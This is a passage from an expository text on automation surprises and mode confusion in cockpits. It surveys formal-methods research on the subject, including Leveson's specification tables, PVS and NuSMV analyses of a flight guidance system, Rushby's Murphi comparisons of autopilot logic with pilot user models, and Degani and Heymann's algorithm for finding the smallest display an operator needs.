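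In *SpecTRM*, Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl describe a language for writing black-box requirements in this form. While specifying an aircraft collision avoidance system, they had learned that computer scientists, engineers and pilots could read the same notation differently, so they left the features that had caused trouble out of the new language. It presents each mode change as a table in which the rows list conditions and each column gives one combination of conditions that triggers the change. A pilot can check the table without training in mathematical logic, and a computer can search it.

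### The descent controller

Rodriguez and colleagues applied the list to their invented descent logic, in which an aircraft that is flying too fast levels off by itself. They warned readers not to apply any of it to the real MD-11, because the requirements document they used did not match the aircraft's current software.

They drew the pilot's tasks, the displays and the expected behaviour of the automation as separate diagrams and linked them wherever one affected another. The change to Descent Path Overspeed mode depended only on altitude and speed, and no pilot action was linked to it, so it was an indirect mode change. It also had no link to the flight mode annunciator, which showed the lack of feedback.

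The gap was also in the requirements document. Rodriguez and colleagues found that its definition of the overspeed mode mentioned no display. A separate section on the annunciator listed an "add drag" message that could depend on the overspeed mode, but nothing connected the two entries. That listing makes the finding about the annunciator less certain, since the case study puts the message on the navigation display and treats the annunciator as unchanging. Either way, an engineer reading the mode's definition could not tell what the crew would see.

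They outlined a simple routine to find such gaps. The computer would go through every state change in the specification and collect each condition that refers to a given mode. If none of those conditions belongs to a display, the crew has no direct indication of that mode.

The descent logic also behaved inconsistently. It shows two messages that look like matching instructions, but the pilot has to follow only one. If the aircraft is more than five knots above its target speed, the navigation display shows "ADD DRAG", and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. If it is more than five knots below, the display shows "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot does not have to do anything, because the automation will add thrust if the speed falls to ten knots below the target.

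A pilot who has learned to wait after "REDUCE DRAG" might also wait after "ADD DRAG", and the speed could then rise until the aircraft levels off in overspeed mode. Rodriguez and colleagues identified this asymmetry between the messages but did not test whether it misleads pilots. The asymmetry also has a practical reason, since the automation in this design can control the thrust but leaves the speed brakes to the pilot. Requiring the pilot to respond to both messages would make the behaviour consistent but add work. An easier remedy would be to reword "REDUCE DRAG" as information about the speed.

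The pilot's guide and the specification contradicted each other on early descent, when the crew leave the cruising altitude before the programmed point. According to the pilot's guide, the programmed vertical profile disengages as soon as the pilot selects a lower altitude and a vertical speed. The specification, however, allowed the early descent procedure only while the profile was in use. Finding this required comparing the specification with what a pilot would expect, which is also the basis of the method Rushby and colleagues developed.

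The students who modelled the whole vertical flight control system needed about eight person-months, though they were new to both the aircraft and the language. When checking the model, they could follow individual tables easily but found it almost impossible to keep the whole system in mind or predict what a change in one table would do elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues thought that expert reviewers would still find the most important errors in such models, since no tool could contain all the knowledge of flying, regulation and psychology needed.

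### The flight guidance system

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, automated more of the search. They studied a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's actual position, speed and attitude with the desired ones to calculate pitch and roll commands for the autopilot. Its mode logic determines which modes are active, and its control laws calculate the commands for those modes. The researchers modelled only the mode logic. Their example combined features of several real systems and did not describe any aircraft in service.

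In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues represented each mode as a small state machine. Navigation mode, for example, could be cleared, armed or active. Rules linking the machines required exactly one lateral mode and exactly one vertical mode to be active whenever the flight director was on.

They connected a running version of the model to a mock-up of a flight deck, so that pilots could press buttons and watch the modes change on a diagram. They then translated the model by hand into the language of PVS, a theorem prover, which is a program that helps its user prove what follows logically from a description. A proof covers every input and state that the model allows, not only the inputs somebody tests.

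To find indirect mode changes, the researchers used PVS to try to prove that the mode never changes without crew input, which they knew to be false. The proof failed, and the parts that PVS could not prove gave the conditions under which such changes occur. In one case, if the aircraft exceeds its speed limit while the flight director is off, the system turns the flight director on and selects its roll and pitch modes. The model was unfinished, and the researchers intended to use a different vertical mode in the final version.

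Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, extended this approach to more of the categories. They wrote the specification in a language from Leveson's group and translated it automatically for PVS and the model checker NuSMV. A model checker searches every reachable state of a state machine for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to that state.

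For each category, the analyst needs a claim that would be true if the feature were absent. The results in this table come from both studies:

| Feature | Claim to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect mode change | The mode never changes without an input from the crew | False, for example when the aircraft flies too fast |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Pressing the heading button always switches heading mode on or off | True in the early model |
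| Operator authority limit | Every input from the crew causes a visible change | False, since the system ignores some inputs |
| Unintended side effect | The flight director switch changes only the flight director | False, since it can also turn the mode names on or off |
| Ambiguous interface | The effect of an input does not depend on the current state | False for the flight director switch, whose effect on the mode names depends on several other settings |
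| Lack of feedback | Any two states with different modes have different displays | True for the displays on the active side |

The claim about operator authority limits covers only cases where the system ignored a command, because the model's inputs were all button presses and similar commands. The researchers could not examine the kind of limit that contributed to the Nagoya crash, where the pilot was pushing continuously against the autopilot.

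### What the searches found

Some of the most useful results concern roll mode. A committee of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists had picked it as one of the modes whose entry might surprise a crew. Pilots never select it directly. The system falls back on it when the active lateral mode ends, which can happen in many ways.

Joshi and colleagues began with 19 known ways into roll mode and tried to prove that each led there. Some needed correcting. For example, pressing the flight level change switch while the mode names are off selects roll mode unless somebody presses the heading switch at the same moment. The researchers then tried to prove that there was no other way in, but the proof failed and exposed two more, for a total of 21. None of them seemed surprising afterwards, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to produce the list without the tools. Crews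 can hardly learn the conditions for a mode change from a manual if designers cannot list them.

Joshi and colleagues use the term exploration for checking a claim that is probably false in order to learn why it is false. In ordinary verification, the analyst checks a claim that should be true and treats any exception as an error to correct. Most searches for mode confusion are exploration, because pilots and engineers need to review an unexpected way into a mode and may find it acceptable.

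The flight director switch gave another example of how complicated a simple control can be. Joshi and colleagues first proved that pressing it never affects the autopilot. Its effect on the displayed mode names took several attempts to describe. If the names are off, pressing the switch turns them on. If they are already on, they stay on if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise go off:

- this pilot's flight director was off before the press
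- the aircraft is flying too fast
- the autopilot is engaged
- the other pilot's flight director is on.

The researchers then asked whether a pilot could see everything on this list. The first three items appear on the pilot's own display or set off an alarm, but the last appears only on the other pilot's display. A pilot who does not check that display therefore cannot predict what the switch will do. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, a state that changes how the system responds but does not appear on the display.

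They thought this dependence was probably not a significant source of confusion, which is reasonable when it affects only whether the mode names remain visible. It can matter much more if designers make another function depend on it. On the Boeing 777 at San Francisco, turning off one pilot's flight director would have restored automatic speed control only if the other pilot's had been off too.

Miller and Potts found similar problems in the same flight guidance model. Turning the wheel for vertical speed and pitch changed the mode in some situations but not in others, as it did in Palmer's altitude bust. The displays for an armed navigation mode and an armed approach mode also looked alike.

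Butler and colleagues also used their model to check safety. They identified more than 50 properties that the model should have and proved, for example, that its lateral mode is go-around exactly when its vertical mode is. The A300's autopilot would probably have failed this check, because a pilot could cancel the vertical half of a go-around while the lateral half stayed active.

The model checker NuSMV and the theorem prover PVS had different strengths. The mode logic consists almost entirely of on/off values and short lists of options, which suits a model checker, and NuSMV often saved Joshi and colleagues considerable time. But it returns only one counterexample at a time, and the analyst has to work out the general condition behind it before searching again. PVS shows all the unproved cases together but takes much more skill to use. Luettgen and Carreno (1999) modelled the flight guidance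 system in three model checkers and found that their strengths were complementary.

### What a successful proof leaves out

Joshi and colleagues needed PVS for the claim about feedback, because the claim compares two arbitrary states of the system and they could not express this in NuSMV's logic. They proved that whenever two states have different modes, the pilot's display differs too.

This test rules out a design in which the crew could not tell two modes apart, but it does not show that they would notice the difference. In Palmer's altitude bust, the display showed "ALT" if the aircraft would stop at 5,000 feet and omitted it if the aircraft would not, so that annunciator could pass the test. Boeing's displays draw a temporary green box around a new mode name, yet AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes.

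A proof also covers only the part of the system in the model. Butler and colleagues say they could not have found the problem behind the Airbus A330 crash at Toulouse, because the pitch protection was missing from the control laws, which their model did not include. The model also had no autothrottle, so it could not have shown a conflict between autopilot and autothrottle like the one near Schiphol. Tony Lambregts, a specialist in automated controls at the FAA, attributed much of the complexity of flight decks to designing these two systems separately. Modeling both would make the search harder, but many of the worst surprises come from how they interact.

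Even within the model, an analyst can prove only the properties that somebody has thought to write down. Butler and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some necessary properties or stated others incorrectly.

### False alarms

A search can also flag features that are useful or harmless. It would flag altitude capture, an indirect mode change that pilots want. Joshi and colleagues point out that designers cannot remove indirect mode changes without losing the benefits of automation. Many side effects are useful too. If selecting a function turns the system on, the operator is spared a step, and may be confused if the system stays off. Ignoring a command can be harmless when the reason is obvious.

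The definition of a feature can also cause false alarms. Butler and colleagues counted a command as ignored if it did not change the mode. One case PVS returned was turning the vertical speed wheel while vertical speed mode was already active. But pilots normally turn the wheel in that mode to change the rate of climb, so the command may do what they want. A better definition would include the values the pilot has selected as well as the modes.

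The specification alone does not show which of the remaining findings will mislead somebody. It contains the rule for a mode change, but usually not what the crew have learned about the rule, what they are looking at or how busy they are when it applies. Joshi and colleagues therefore proposed having pilots, engineers and human factors experts review the results. To reduce this dependence on specialists, Feary's group at NASA built automatic checks into a prototyping tool for designers with little human factors training (Feary, 2007, *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification*). Such a tool can alert designers to problems early, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

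If the list is long, reviewers may start to dismiss its entries, as crews do with an alarm that sounds too often. One remedy is to rank the findings by the harm they could cause, as Byrnes and Sturton did for the international standard on adaptive cruise control in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*. They turned four of Leveson's six categories into properties that a model checker could test. They left out unintended side effects because these concern parts of the system's state other than its modes, and lack of feedback because it concerns interface design.

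Their search found 116 violations. To rank them, they simulated mathematically what would happen if a driver acted on a mistaken belief about the mode and corrected the mistake after a delay. The simulation covered eight scenarios, which combined two goals, going straight and changing lanes, with other cars that were speeding up or slowing down. They classed 62 of the 116 violations as potentially dangerous because a confused driver could crash from a starting position in which a driver who knew the mode would not.

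The ranking removed almost half of the list, but the remaining 62 items are not all flaws in any particular car. For instance, the standard lets a car that has stopped in traffic start moving again automatically, without specifying the conditions or which of two modes it should enter. Byrnes and Sturton had to allow both possibilities, so the model's behaviour was unpredictable at that point. A manufacturer can make its own cars predictable by choosing one rule, but the omission could still confuse a driver who switches makes.

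Bishop and colleagues have adapted a hazard analysis method from Leveson's group to mode confusion. The method starts with the losses that engineers want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them.

Neither approach shows how often people would be confused. Byrnes and Sturton assume the driver has the wrong mode in mind and calculate the consequences. The flight guidance studies examined a hypothetical system, so there is no incident record to compare with their findings. In a stronger test, analysts would search the specification of an aircraft in service without seeing its incident reports, then check whether pilots had more trouble with the flagged features than with the rest. Incident reports could also help analysts decide where to look first. Miller and Potts cite an MIT study of 184 incidents involving mode awareness, in which 74 per cent of the errors concerned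 vertical navigation.

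## Comparing the automation with a model of its operator

A search for the six features examines only the automation, so it cannot separate mode changes that pilots expect, such as altitude capture, from those that surprise them. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, added a model of the operator. He describes the automation as one state machine and a pilot's plausible beliefs about it as another, called the user model. He then gives both the same events and has a computer look for any point where they do not match.

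The user model should be simpler than the automation, because pilots can use an autopilot without knowing every detail of its logic. A difference between the two matters only when the user model predicts one outcome, such as levelling off at 5,000 feet, and the automation produces another.

Manufacturers usually look for surprises by having test pilots fly simulated missions. A test pilot resembles an airline pilot more closely than a small state machine does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events. A model checker covers all of them, but with a much cruder model of the pilot. Rushby defends this approach by pointing to computer hardware and communication protocols, where searching a simplified model completely has generally exposed more faults than testing part of the real system. Cockpits are harder in one respect, because the analyst also has to guess what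 the pilot believes. Rushby recommends the method as a supplement to trials with pilots.

### The altitude bust as two state machines

Rushby's worked example is the logic behind the altitude bust Palmer described, in which a captain turned the vertical speed wheel just after the autopilot had begun to level the aircraft off. In Rushby's user model, the pilot believes that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude, unless the pilot disarms it.

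These beliefs leave out the autopilot's separate capture mode, ALT CAP. The omission is not necessarily a problem, because a pilot may know about the mode and regard it as just the way the autopilot carries out a capture.

Rushby wrote both machines in the input language of Murphi, a search program from David Dill's group at Stanford University. They need only three variables:

- pitch mode, which is vertical speed, indicated airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold
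- capture armed, which is true while the autopilot's altitude capture is armed
- ideal capture, which is true while the pilot believes that a capture is in force.

Pitch mode and capture armed describe the automation, and ideal capture is the entire user model. Six rules state what each event does to them:

| Event | Effect on the automation | Effect on the user model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | None |
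| Pilot selects indicated airspeed | Pitch mode becomes indicated airspeed | None |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes altitude hold | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture armed switches between true and false | Ideal capture switches between true and false |
| Aircraft nears the target altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes altitude capture and capture armed becomes false | None |
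| Aircraft reaches the target altitude | If capture is armed or pitch mode is altitude capture, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture armed becomes false | Ideal capture becomes false |

The rules contain no speeds, climb rates or altitudes, because the question is only about mode changes. Rushby also said he did not know whether the rules matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, so his results apply to the logic in the table, which reproduces the behaviour Palmer reported.

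To compare the machines, Rushby gave Murphi an invariant, a property that must hold in every reachable state:

ideal capture = (capture armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture)

Both sides must be true or both must be false. The right-hand side has two parts because the automation can be either waiting to begin the level-off or already flying it, a distinction the pilot does not need to make. Rushby and colleagues show this in diagrams by merging the automation's two states into one, called "capture active". The automation's diagram still has one arrow that the pilot's lacks, showing that selecting vertical speed or airspeed can lead from "capture active" to a climb without a limit.

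Murphi took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks the invariant:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | False | False | Holds |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | True | True | Holds |
| Aircraft nears the target altitude | Altitude capture | False | True | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | False | True | Broken |

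These are the events of Palmer's simulator flight. The invariant still holds after the automatic mode change, because the aircraft will level off as the pilot expects. It fails only when the pilot makes a selection that would have been harmless a moment earlier.

### Repairing the autopilot

Leveson and Palmer had already found this fault by writing a specification of the autopilot and reading through it for indirect mode changes. They proposed treating the capture mode as only a way of flying the final curve, and keeping the capture in effect until the aircraft reaches its altitude. Rushby translated this into two changes to the rules. First, capture disarms when the pitch mode becomes altitude hold instead of altitude capture. Second, when the aircraft reaches the target altitude, the autopilot changes to altitude hold if capture is armed, whatever the pitch mode.

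With the repair, the captain could have turned the wheel during the level-off and still stopped at 5,000 feet. But a new search of the repaired design found another surprise that takes only two events, in which the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold.

Suppose a crew are climbing to 5,000 feet with the capture armed when a controller tells them to stop briefly at 3,000. They select altitude hold, which disarms the capture in the repaired design, but the capture is still armed in the user model. When the crew resume the climb in vertical speed mode, the aircraft will go through 5,000 feet, so the repair causes the original problem in a different situation. Leveson and Palmer's specification contains this flaw, which they had not reported. They had warned, however, that their repair might conflict with other things the autopilot was meant to do, and that the autopilot's designers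 would have to decide.

Rushby did not know what a real aircraft does in this situation and thought several behaviours would be reasonable. He chose to have altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it, so that the capture takes effect again when the climb resumes.

The next search found a surprise involving the capture button. The pilot presses it to arm the capture, then presses it again to cancel after the aircraft has begun to level off near its target. Ideal capture and capture armed both become false, but the pitch mode is still altitude capture, so the aircraft goes on levelling off although the pilot thinks the capture is cancelled. An unwanted level-off is usually less dangerous than an unlimited climb, but the pilot has still lost track of what the autopilot will do. The original design had a similar fault, because a press during the level-off would have armed the capture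 again when the pilot meant to cancel it.

Rushby saw no obvious best answer and, for simplicity, made the autopilot ignore the button during the level-off. The search then ended without an error after exploring 7 states and firing rules 41 times. Vertical speed, airspeed and altitude hold can each occur with the capture armed or disarmed, which makes six states. The seventh is altitude capture, which now occurs only with the capture armed. All six events can happen in each state, except that the button does nothing in altitude capture, so rules fire 42 − 1 = 41 times.

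The repaired logic agrees with the user model only because Rushby's change removes the button press from both, so the pilot has to know that the button does nothing during the level-off. A pilot who does not know this may press it, believe the capture is cancelled and be just as surprised as before. Leveson's list of six features also includes ignoring a command, as an operator authority limit.

Leveson and Palmer foresaw another problem. If the capture stays armed when a pilot turns the wheel near the target altitude, the autopilot may change to vertical speed and immediately back to altitude capture, because the aircraft is still close to the target. They suggested that the design might need some resistance to rapid switching. Murphi would report no error, because ideal capture and the right-hand side of the invariant both stay true throughout the switching.

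### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far the pilot in the model has a perfect memory. To represent an imperfect one, Rushby added a rule called "whoops", which can fire at any time and reverses the value of ideal capture, so that the pilot misremembers whether the capture is armed. Murphi found numerous errors, as expected, because nothing in the model could correct the mistake.

Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. The pilot looks at it before every action, which the rules represent by setting ideal capture to match the light. Rushby also relaxed the test so that the two machines need to agree only immediately after the pilot acts, because a temporary mistake does no harm in this model if the pilot does nothing. With these changes, Murphi found no errors, provided the autopilot still ignored the button during the level-off. The pilot's belief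 could still be wrong when the aircraft neared its target, but the pilot did not act on it.

The result makes a good case for the light, but the model omits the interval between looking and acting. Each rule sets the pilot's belief and carries out the action in a single step, so no mode change can come between them. The MD-88's annunciator was already much like Rushby's light, showing "ALT" while the capture was armed. If the pilot always looked first, these rules would not produce Palmer's bust even with the original autopilot. The pilot would see that "ALT" had gone and know that turning the wheel would remove the limit on the climb, whereas the captain in the simulator had a tenth of a second to see the change.

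A model could represent this by splitting the pilot's action into a look and a press and allowing other events in between. That would make the search larger, but none of these searches took more than a quarter of a second or involved more than 14 states, and model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states.

### What a simplified model can establish

The rules also allow physically impossible flights. For example, an aircraft can reach its target altitude and only then come near it, or come near it several times in a row. Rushby left these sequences in on purpose, because if a model that permits them contains no forbidden state, a stricter model that permits fewer of the same sequences cannot contain one either. If the search returns an impossible sequence, the analyst adds the missing restriction and repeats the search.

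This reasoning works for properties that forbid something, like the invariant, but not for properties that require something to happen eventually, such as the aircraft levelling off. This is because a loose model may include endless sequences in which the aircraft never levels off.

Rushby describes his aim as refutation, which means looking for faults rather than trying to prove there are none. A simplified model suits that aim because a counterexample is a short list of events that engineers can try on the real system. If the real system does the same thing, the fault is real even though the model leaves out details.

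A search that finds nothing gives much weaker evidence because it covers only what is in the model, as do the proofs about the flight guidance system. Loose rules about the order of events do not make up for leaving out parts such as an autothrottle or a second pilot, because those parts can produce sequences that the model never includes. The search therefore shows only that Rushby's final version is free of one kind of disagreement, between one set of beliefs and six rules.

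Writing the pilot's beliefs as a state machine also has practical advantages. Analysts usually give a model checker its property as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what always or eventually happens. Leveson and Palmer had described the pilot's belief as an expectation that arming the capture eventually leads to reaching and holding the altitude. Written as a formula, this needs a model of the aircraft's climb and an exception for a pilot who cancels the capture, which Rushby found hard to express. In a state machine, cancelling is just another event, and the invariant compares only modes, so the climb doesn't have to be modelled.

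### Where the user model comes from

Rushby chose the MD-88 beliefs because they seemed plausible. Training manuals are a more systematic source, but pilots do not retain everything they learn. Denis Javaux, a work psychologist at the University of Liège, proposed that pilots simplify their mental models in two ways, which *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) summarises. In frequential simplification, pilots forget mode changes, or conditions for them, that they rarely encounter. In inferential simplification, they merge similar rules into one and lose the differences.

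An analyst could in principle extract a state machine from the manual and simplify it mechanically in these two ways, but most published examples use cruder models. Bass and colleagues describe their earlier user models as little more than expectations about whether the aircraft will climb or descend. One of these models concerned the Boeing 737 autopilot, which Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, identifies only as a widely used type.

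In *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000) tested the idea of forgetting on a practical case, the Airbus A320's speed protection. In its vertical speed and flight path angle modes, the A320's autopilot prioritizes the commanded descent over airspeed. If the aircraft exceeded the maximum speed for its flap setting, the original protection switched the autopilot to an "open" mode, in which it prioritizes airspeed and flies toward the altitude set on the control panel. The mode was open descent if that altitude was below the aircraft and open climb if it was above.

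During an approach, crews set the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. Once the aircraft had descended below that altitude, the protection could produce only a climb. Extending the flaps lowers the speed limit, so a crew who extended them too early could find the aircraft climbing when they expected it to descend. This happened at airlines several times. A similar protection on the A310 led to the 1994 incident near Paris Orly.

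Crow and colleagues described the A320 logic with six variables and about ten rules, and stated as an invariant that a descending aircraft never changes to open climb. Using the model checker Murphi, they found the sequence that violates it. They then modelled the protection that Airbus later offered, which stays in the same mode and reduces the rate of descent, and found no problem. Finally, they added a user model in which the pilot had forgotten the change to open climb, since most pilots would rarely see it. With this model, Murphi detected the automation surprise in the original design.

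They acknowledge that they were reconstructing a known event. The comparison between the two protections is still useful because designers could have made it before building either one, just by changing a rule and running the analysis again.

### Adding the aircraft

Bass and colleagues, including Rushby, object that in these examples "no aircraft is present". The searches compare a pilot's beliefs with the state of the automation, which the pilot often cannot see. In a cockpit, a surprise happens when the pilot sees on the instruments, or feels, the aircraft doing something unexpected.

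Adding an aircraft to the model makes the search much harder. Speed and altitude change continuously, and engineers describe them with differential equations that vary with the flap setting. A hybrid system is one that combines such equations with changes of mode. Formal methods for searching hybrid systems can seldom handle more than five continuous variables. Simulators handle the equations well but fly one scenario at a time, so they may miss one that would reveal a problem.

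Bass and colleagues argue that human-automation interaction does not require exact equations, because pilots can predict an aircraft's motion only roughly. They replace the equations with simple relations. For example, if the nose points up and nothing else changes, the altitude at any later moment will be greater than it is now. The program may assign any future speeds and altitudes that the relations allow.

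The A320 model has separate parts for the pilots, the automation and the aircraft. The pilots have a "mental mode" of climbing, descending or level flight, which governs their actions, so they extend the flaps only when they intend to descend. Another part rejects any sequence that violates the model's relations, and an observer raises an alarm if the aircraft climbs by more than 90 feet in one step while the pilots are in the descending mode.

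Ordinary model checkers need a finite number of states, but speed and altitude can take any value in a range. Bass and colleagues therefore used infinite bounded model checking, which expresses the search for a violation as logical and arithmetic conditions. A solver then looks for values that produce a violation within a limited number of steps, here up to 20. If it finds none, a longer sequence may still contain one, unless the analyst extends the method to prove the general case.

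The search found a violation almost at once, but it was useless because the airspeed changed unrealistically. It jumped in one step from 200 to 401, just over the maximum of 400, which triggered the speed protection, and later fell to zero while the aircraft went on flying. The relations allowed this because they did not constrain how speed changes.

Bass and colleagues then limited the change in speed to 10 per step and tied altitude more closely to the angle of the nose. In the next violation, the aircraft is at 3,000 feet with 3,291 feet set on the control panel. The pilots begin a shallow descent and extend the flaps, which lowers the speed limit from 400 to 180. Because the aircraft is flying at about 200, the automation changes to open climb and takes it up to 3,291 feet. The order of events is the one that had surprised crews, but the angles are still only hundredths of a degree, and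 Bass and colleagues chose the speed limits somewhat arbitrarily.

Rushby (2016) calls this modelling approximate but sound in his lecture slides, *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*, because it includes everything the real aircraft can do. That is too strong if the angle of the nose has its usual meaning. Bass and colleagues note that an aircraft may lose height with its nose up in a downdraught. Flight 1951 descended towards Schiphol while its autopilot kept raising the nose, and the relations would reject that sequence. Bass and colleagues also distinguish restrictions that make the model more accurate from those that only steer the search towards a believable example. Restrictions that only steer the search may also exclude real flights, and then a search that finds nothing cannot support a claim of safety. They do no harm when the purpose is to find a scenario worth testing.

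### Model checking combined with simulation

The relations also leave out time. A step in the search has no fixed length, so the search can show that extending the flaps leads to a climb, but not how quickly the climb develops or how long the crew have to respond, both of which matter a great deal near the ground.

Bass and colleagues therefore use the search to choose scenarios for a more accurate simulator. Rushby and researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology reproduced the A320 sequence in a simulation that represents the crew's work as well as the aircraft. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, studied the speed protection behind the Orly incident with both methods and concluded that model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. In an agent-based simulation like theirs, separate programs represent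 the participants, and their interaction produces the outcome.

*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014), a fuller version of this work, reports that both methods found the surprise from Orly and that the simulation found additional surprises in the same logic. This need not contradict Rushby's argument that a complete search of a simple model beats a partial search of a detailed one, because a search is complete only for the behaviour its model contains. A simulation with realistic motion and timing can produce surprises that a cruder model cannot represent. The result favours using the model checker to find unusual sequences that nobody would think to simulate, and the simulator to test whether they happen and what else goes wrong.

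### Nobody can observe a mental model

The method depends on a user model, but an analyst cannot directly observe a pilot's beliefs to check it. Two pilots of the same aircraft may have different beliefs about how the automation works. The same pilot learns and forgets, and under pressure may use only part of what he or she knows.

Rushby accepts this but replies that the method does not need any particular pilot's beliefs, because it aims to find designs that invite errors, not to explain psychology. Rushby and colleagues add that comparing the automation with one pilot's mental model would reveal little about the design in general. A generic model from the training material is more useful, as is an explicit requirement, such as that a certain button should switch a function on and off.

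Rushby took the argument further in his 2016 lecture. He argued that any plausible mental model should let pilots predict whether their actions will make the aircraft climb or descend, and that many cockpit systems fail even when compared with models that contain nothing else. This is a good reply for the faults the method finds, because the less a user model assumes, the harder it is for a manufacturer to dismiss a disagreement by saying that no competent pilot would think that way. For example, few people would say that of a crew who expected a descending aircraft to keep descending.

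The altitude hold surprise is less certain because it depends on which user model is assumed. In Rushby's version, a pilot who selects altitude hold believes that the capture is still armed. But in the three-state diagram that he drew with Crow and Palmer, altitude hold and an active capture exclude each other, so the pilot believes the capture has ended. With that user model, Leveson and Palmer's repair would cause no surprise at that point. Rushby and his colleagues had simplified the diagram for explanation, but both beliefs are reasonable, and only asking pilots could show which is more common.

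The reply also does not cover faults that the method misses. Some pilots hold beliefs that appear in no manual, such as the San Francisco trainee's about the autothrottle and the Sumburgh captain's about lightning strikes. Rushby suggested comparing pilots' model of one aircraft, such as the A320, with the automation of another, such as the A340, to see what conversion training should emphasise. This would bring some beliefs like these into the search. Analysts could also turn common wrong answers from questionnaires, like those Mauro and colleagues collected, into user models and run each one.

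Even an accurate user model covers only part of a pilot's thinking. Rushby points out that his approach does not deal with difficulty recalling the right model or with excessive demands on attention. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew what "DR" meant but never noticed it on their receiver, so a search based on a model in which they read the screen would have found nothing wrong.

Another weakness is hindsight. The MD-88 and A320 studies each began with a surprise that had already happened, and the researchers knew what they were looking for when they wrote down the pilot's beliefs. The studies showed that the method can quickly reproduce known faults and can find new ones in a proposed repair. They are weaker evidence that it would have found the original faults before anybody flew the aircraft. In 2002 Rushby still hoped to evaluate the method on a more realistic example.

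When the method finds a disagreement between the automation and the user model, it does not determine which is wrong. Designers can change the automation, add a display or correct the manual. If the user model comes from the manufacturer's manual, a disagreement means that pilots who believe the manual will mispredict the aircraft's behavior. The error existed before any pilot acted on it, whichever document the manufacturer corrects.

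Analysts can also ask what pilots would have to believe for the automation never to surprise them, which avoids guessing what pilots actually believe. Rushby proposed using the answer to measure the system's complexity. If even the simplest user model that accurately tracks the automation needs many states, or requires the pilot to remember a sequence of earlier modes, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

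## Working out the least an operator must know

An analyst can work backwards from a machine to find out what its operators would have to believe for it never to surprise them. In 2002, Asaf Degani, a researcher at NASA, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, published a method for doing this. It includes a check on whether a given display and user model are good enough for a given machine, and an algorithm that uses the machine alone to generate the smallest display and user model that would pass the check.

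The algorithm removes some of the guesswork in the methods described so far, because the analyst doesn't have to decide what pilots probably think. It produces a list of what the crew must be able to see and know, which a designer can compare with the annunciator and the manual.

### Running the machine and the user model together

Degani and Heymann describe the machine and the user model as separate state machines, then combine them into one whose states each pair the machine's actual state with the state the user believes it is in. A computer searches these pairs for three kinds of fault, which they call error, blocking and augmenting states. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, compare this check with their own and quote its basic requirement, that the two models must "march in synchronization".

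In an error state, the user believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user model, while in an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine will not make. The San Francisco crew faced a blocking state, since they had no reason to think that two flight director switches could restore automatic speed control. The Nagoya crew faced an augmenting state when they apparently pressed the landing mode button, which did nothing during a go-around.

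These conditions apply to any machine, so the analyst does not need to invent an invariant for each one, whereas Rushby invented one for altitude capture. Someone still has to decide which of the machine's states the operator needs to tell apart. A pilot may need to know whether the aircraft is climbing or level, for instance, but not which of two computers is flying it.

### Merging states by hand

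The algorithm starts from that decision. It sorts the machine's states into the groups that the operator must distinguish, then looks within each group for states that can share one name on the display. Two states can share a name only if every event that can happen in both leads to states that can also share a name. Otherwise, an operator who saw only the shared name could not predict what happens next.

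A simplified version of the logic behind Palmer's altitude bust is small enough to work through by hand. It has six states and four events, and it leaves out the controls for arming and cancelling the capture. Each number in the table is the state an event leads to, and a dash means the event cannot happen in that state.

| State | Pilot selects vertical speed | Pilot selects airspeed | Aircraft nears target | Aircraft reaches target |
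|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vertical speed, capture armed | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 2. Airspeed, capture armed | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 3. Capture mode, levelling off | 4 | 5 | – | 6 |
| 4. Vertical speed, no capture | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Airspeed, no capture | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Altitude hold | 4 | 5 | – | – |

Suppose the pilot must always know whether the aircraft is climbing or holding its altitude. States 1 to 5 are climbing and state 6 is holding, so a display with two words might be enough. The algorithm tests this by comparing the ten possible pairs of climbing states.

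When the aircraft reaches its target, state 3 changes to holding but states 4 and 5 keep climbing, so state 3 cannot share a name with 4 or 5. The algorithm uses that result on the next pass. Nearing the target takes states 1 and 2 to state 3 but leaves 4 and 5 where they are, so neither 1 nor 2 can share a name with 4 or 5. On the pass after that, the algorithm compares what happens when the operator selects vertical speed, which leads from state 3 to state 4 but from states 1 and 2 to state 1. States 1 and 4 already need different names, so state 3 cannot share a name with 1 or 2.

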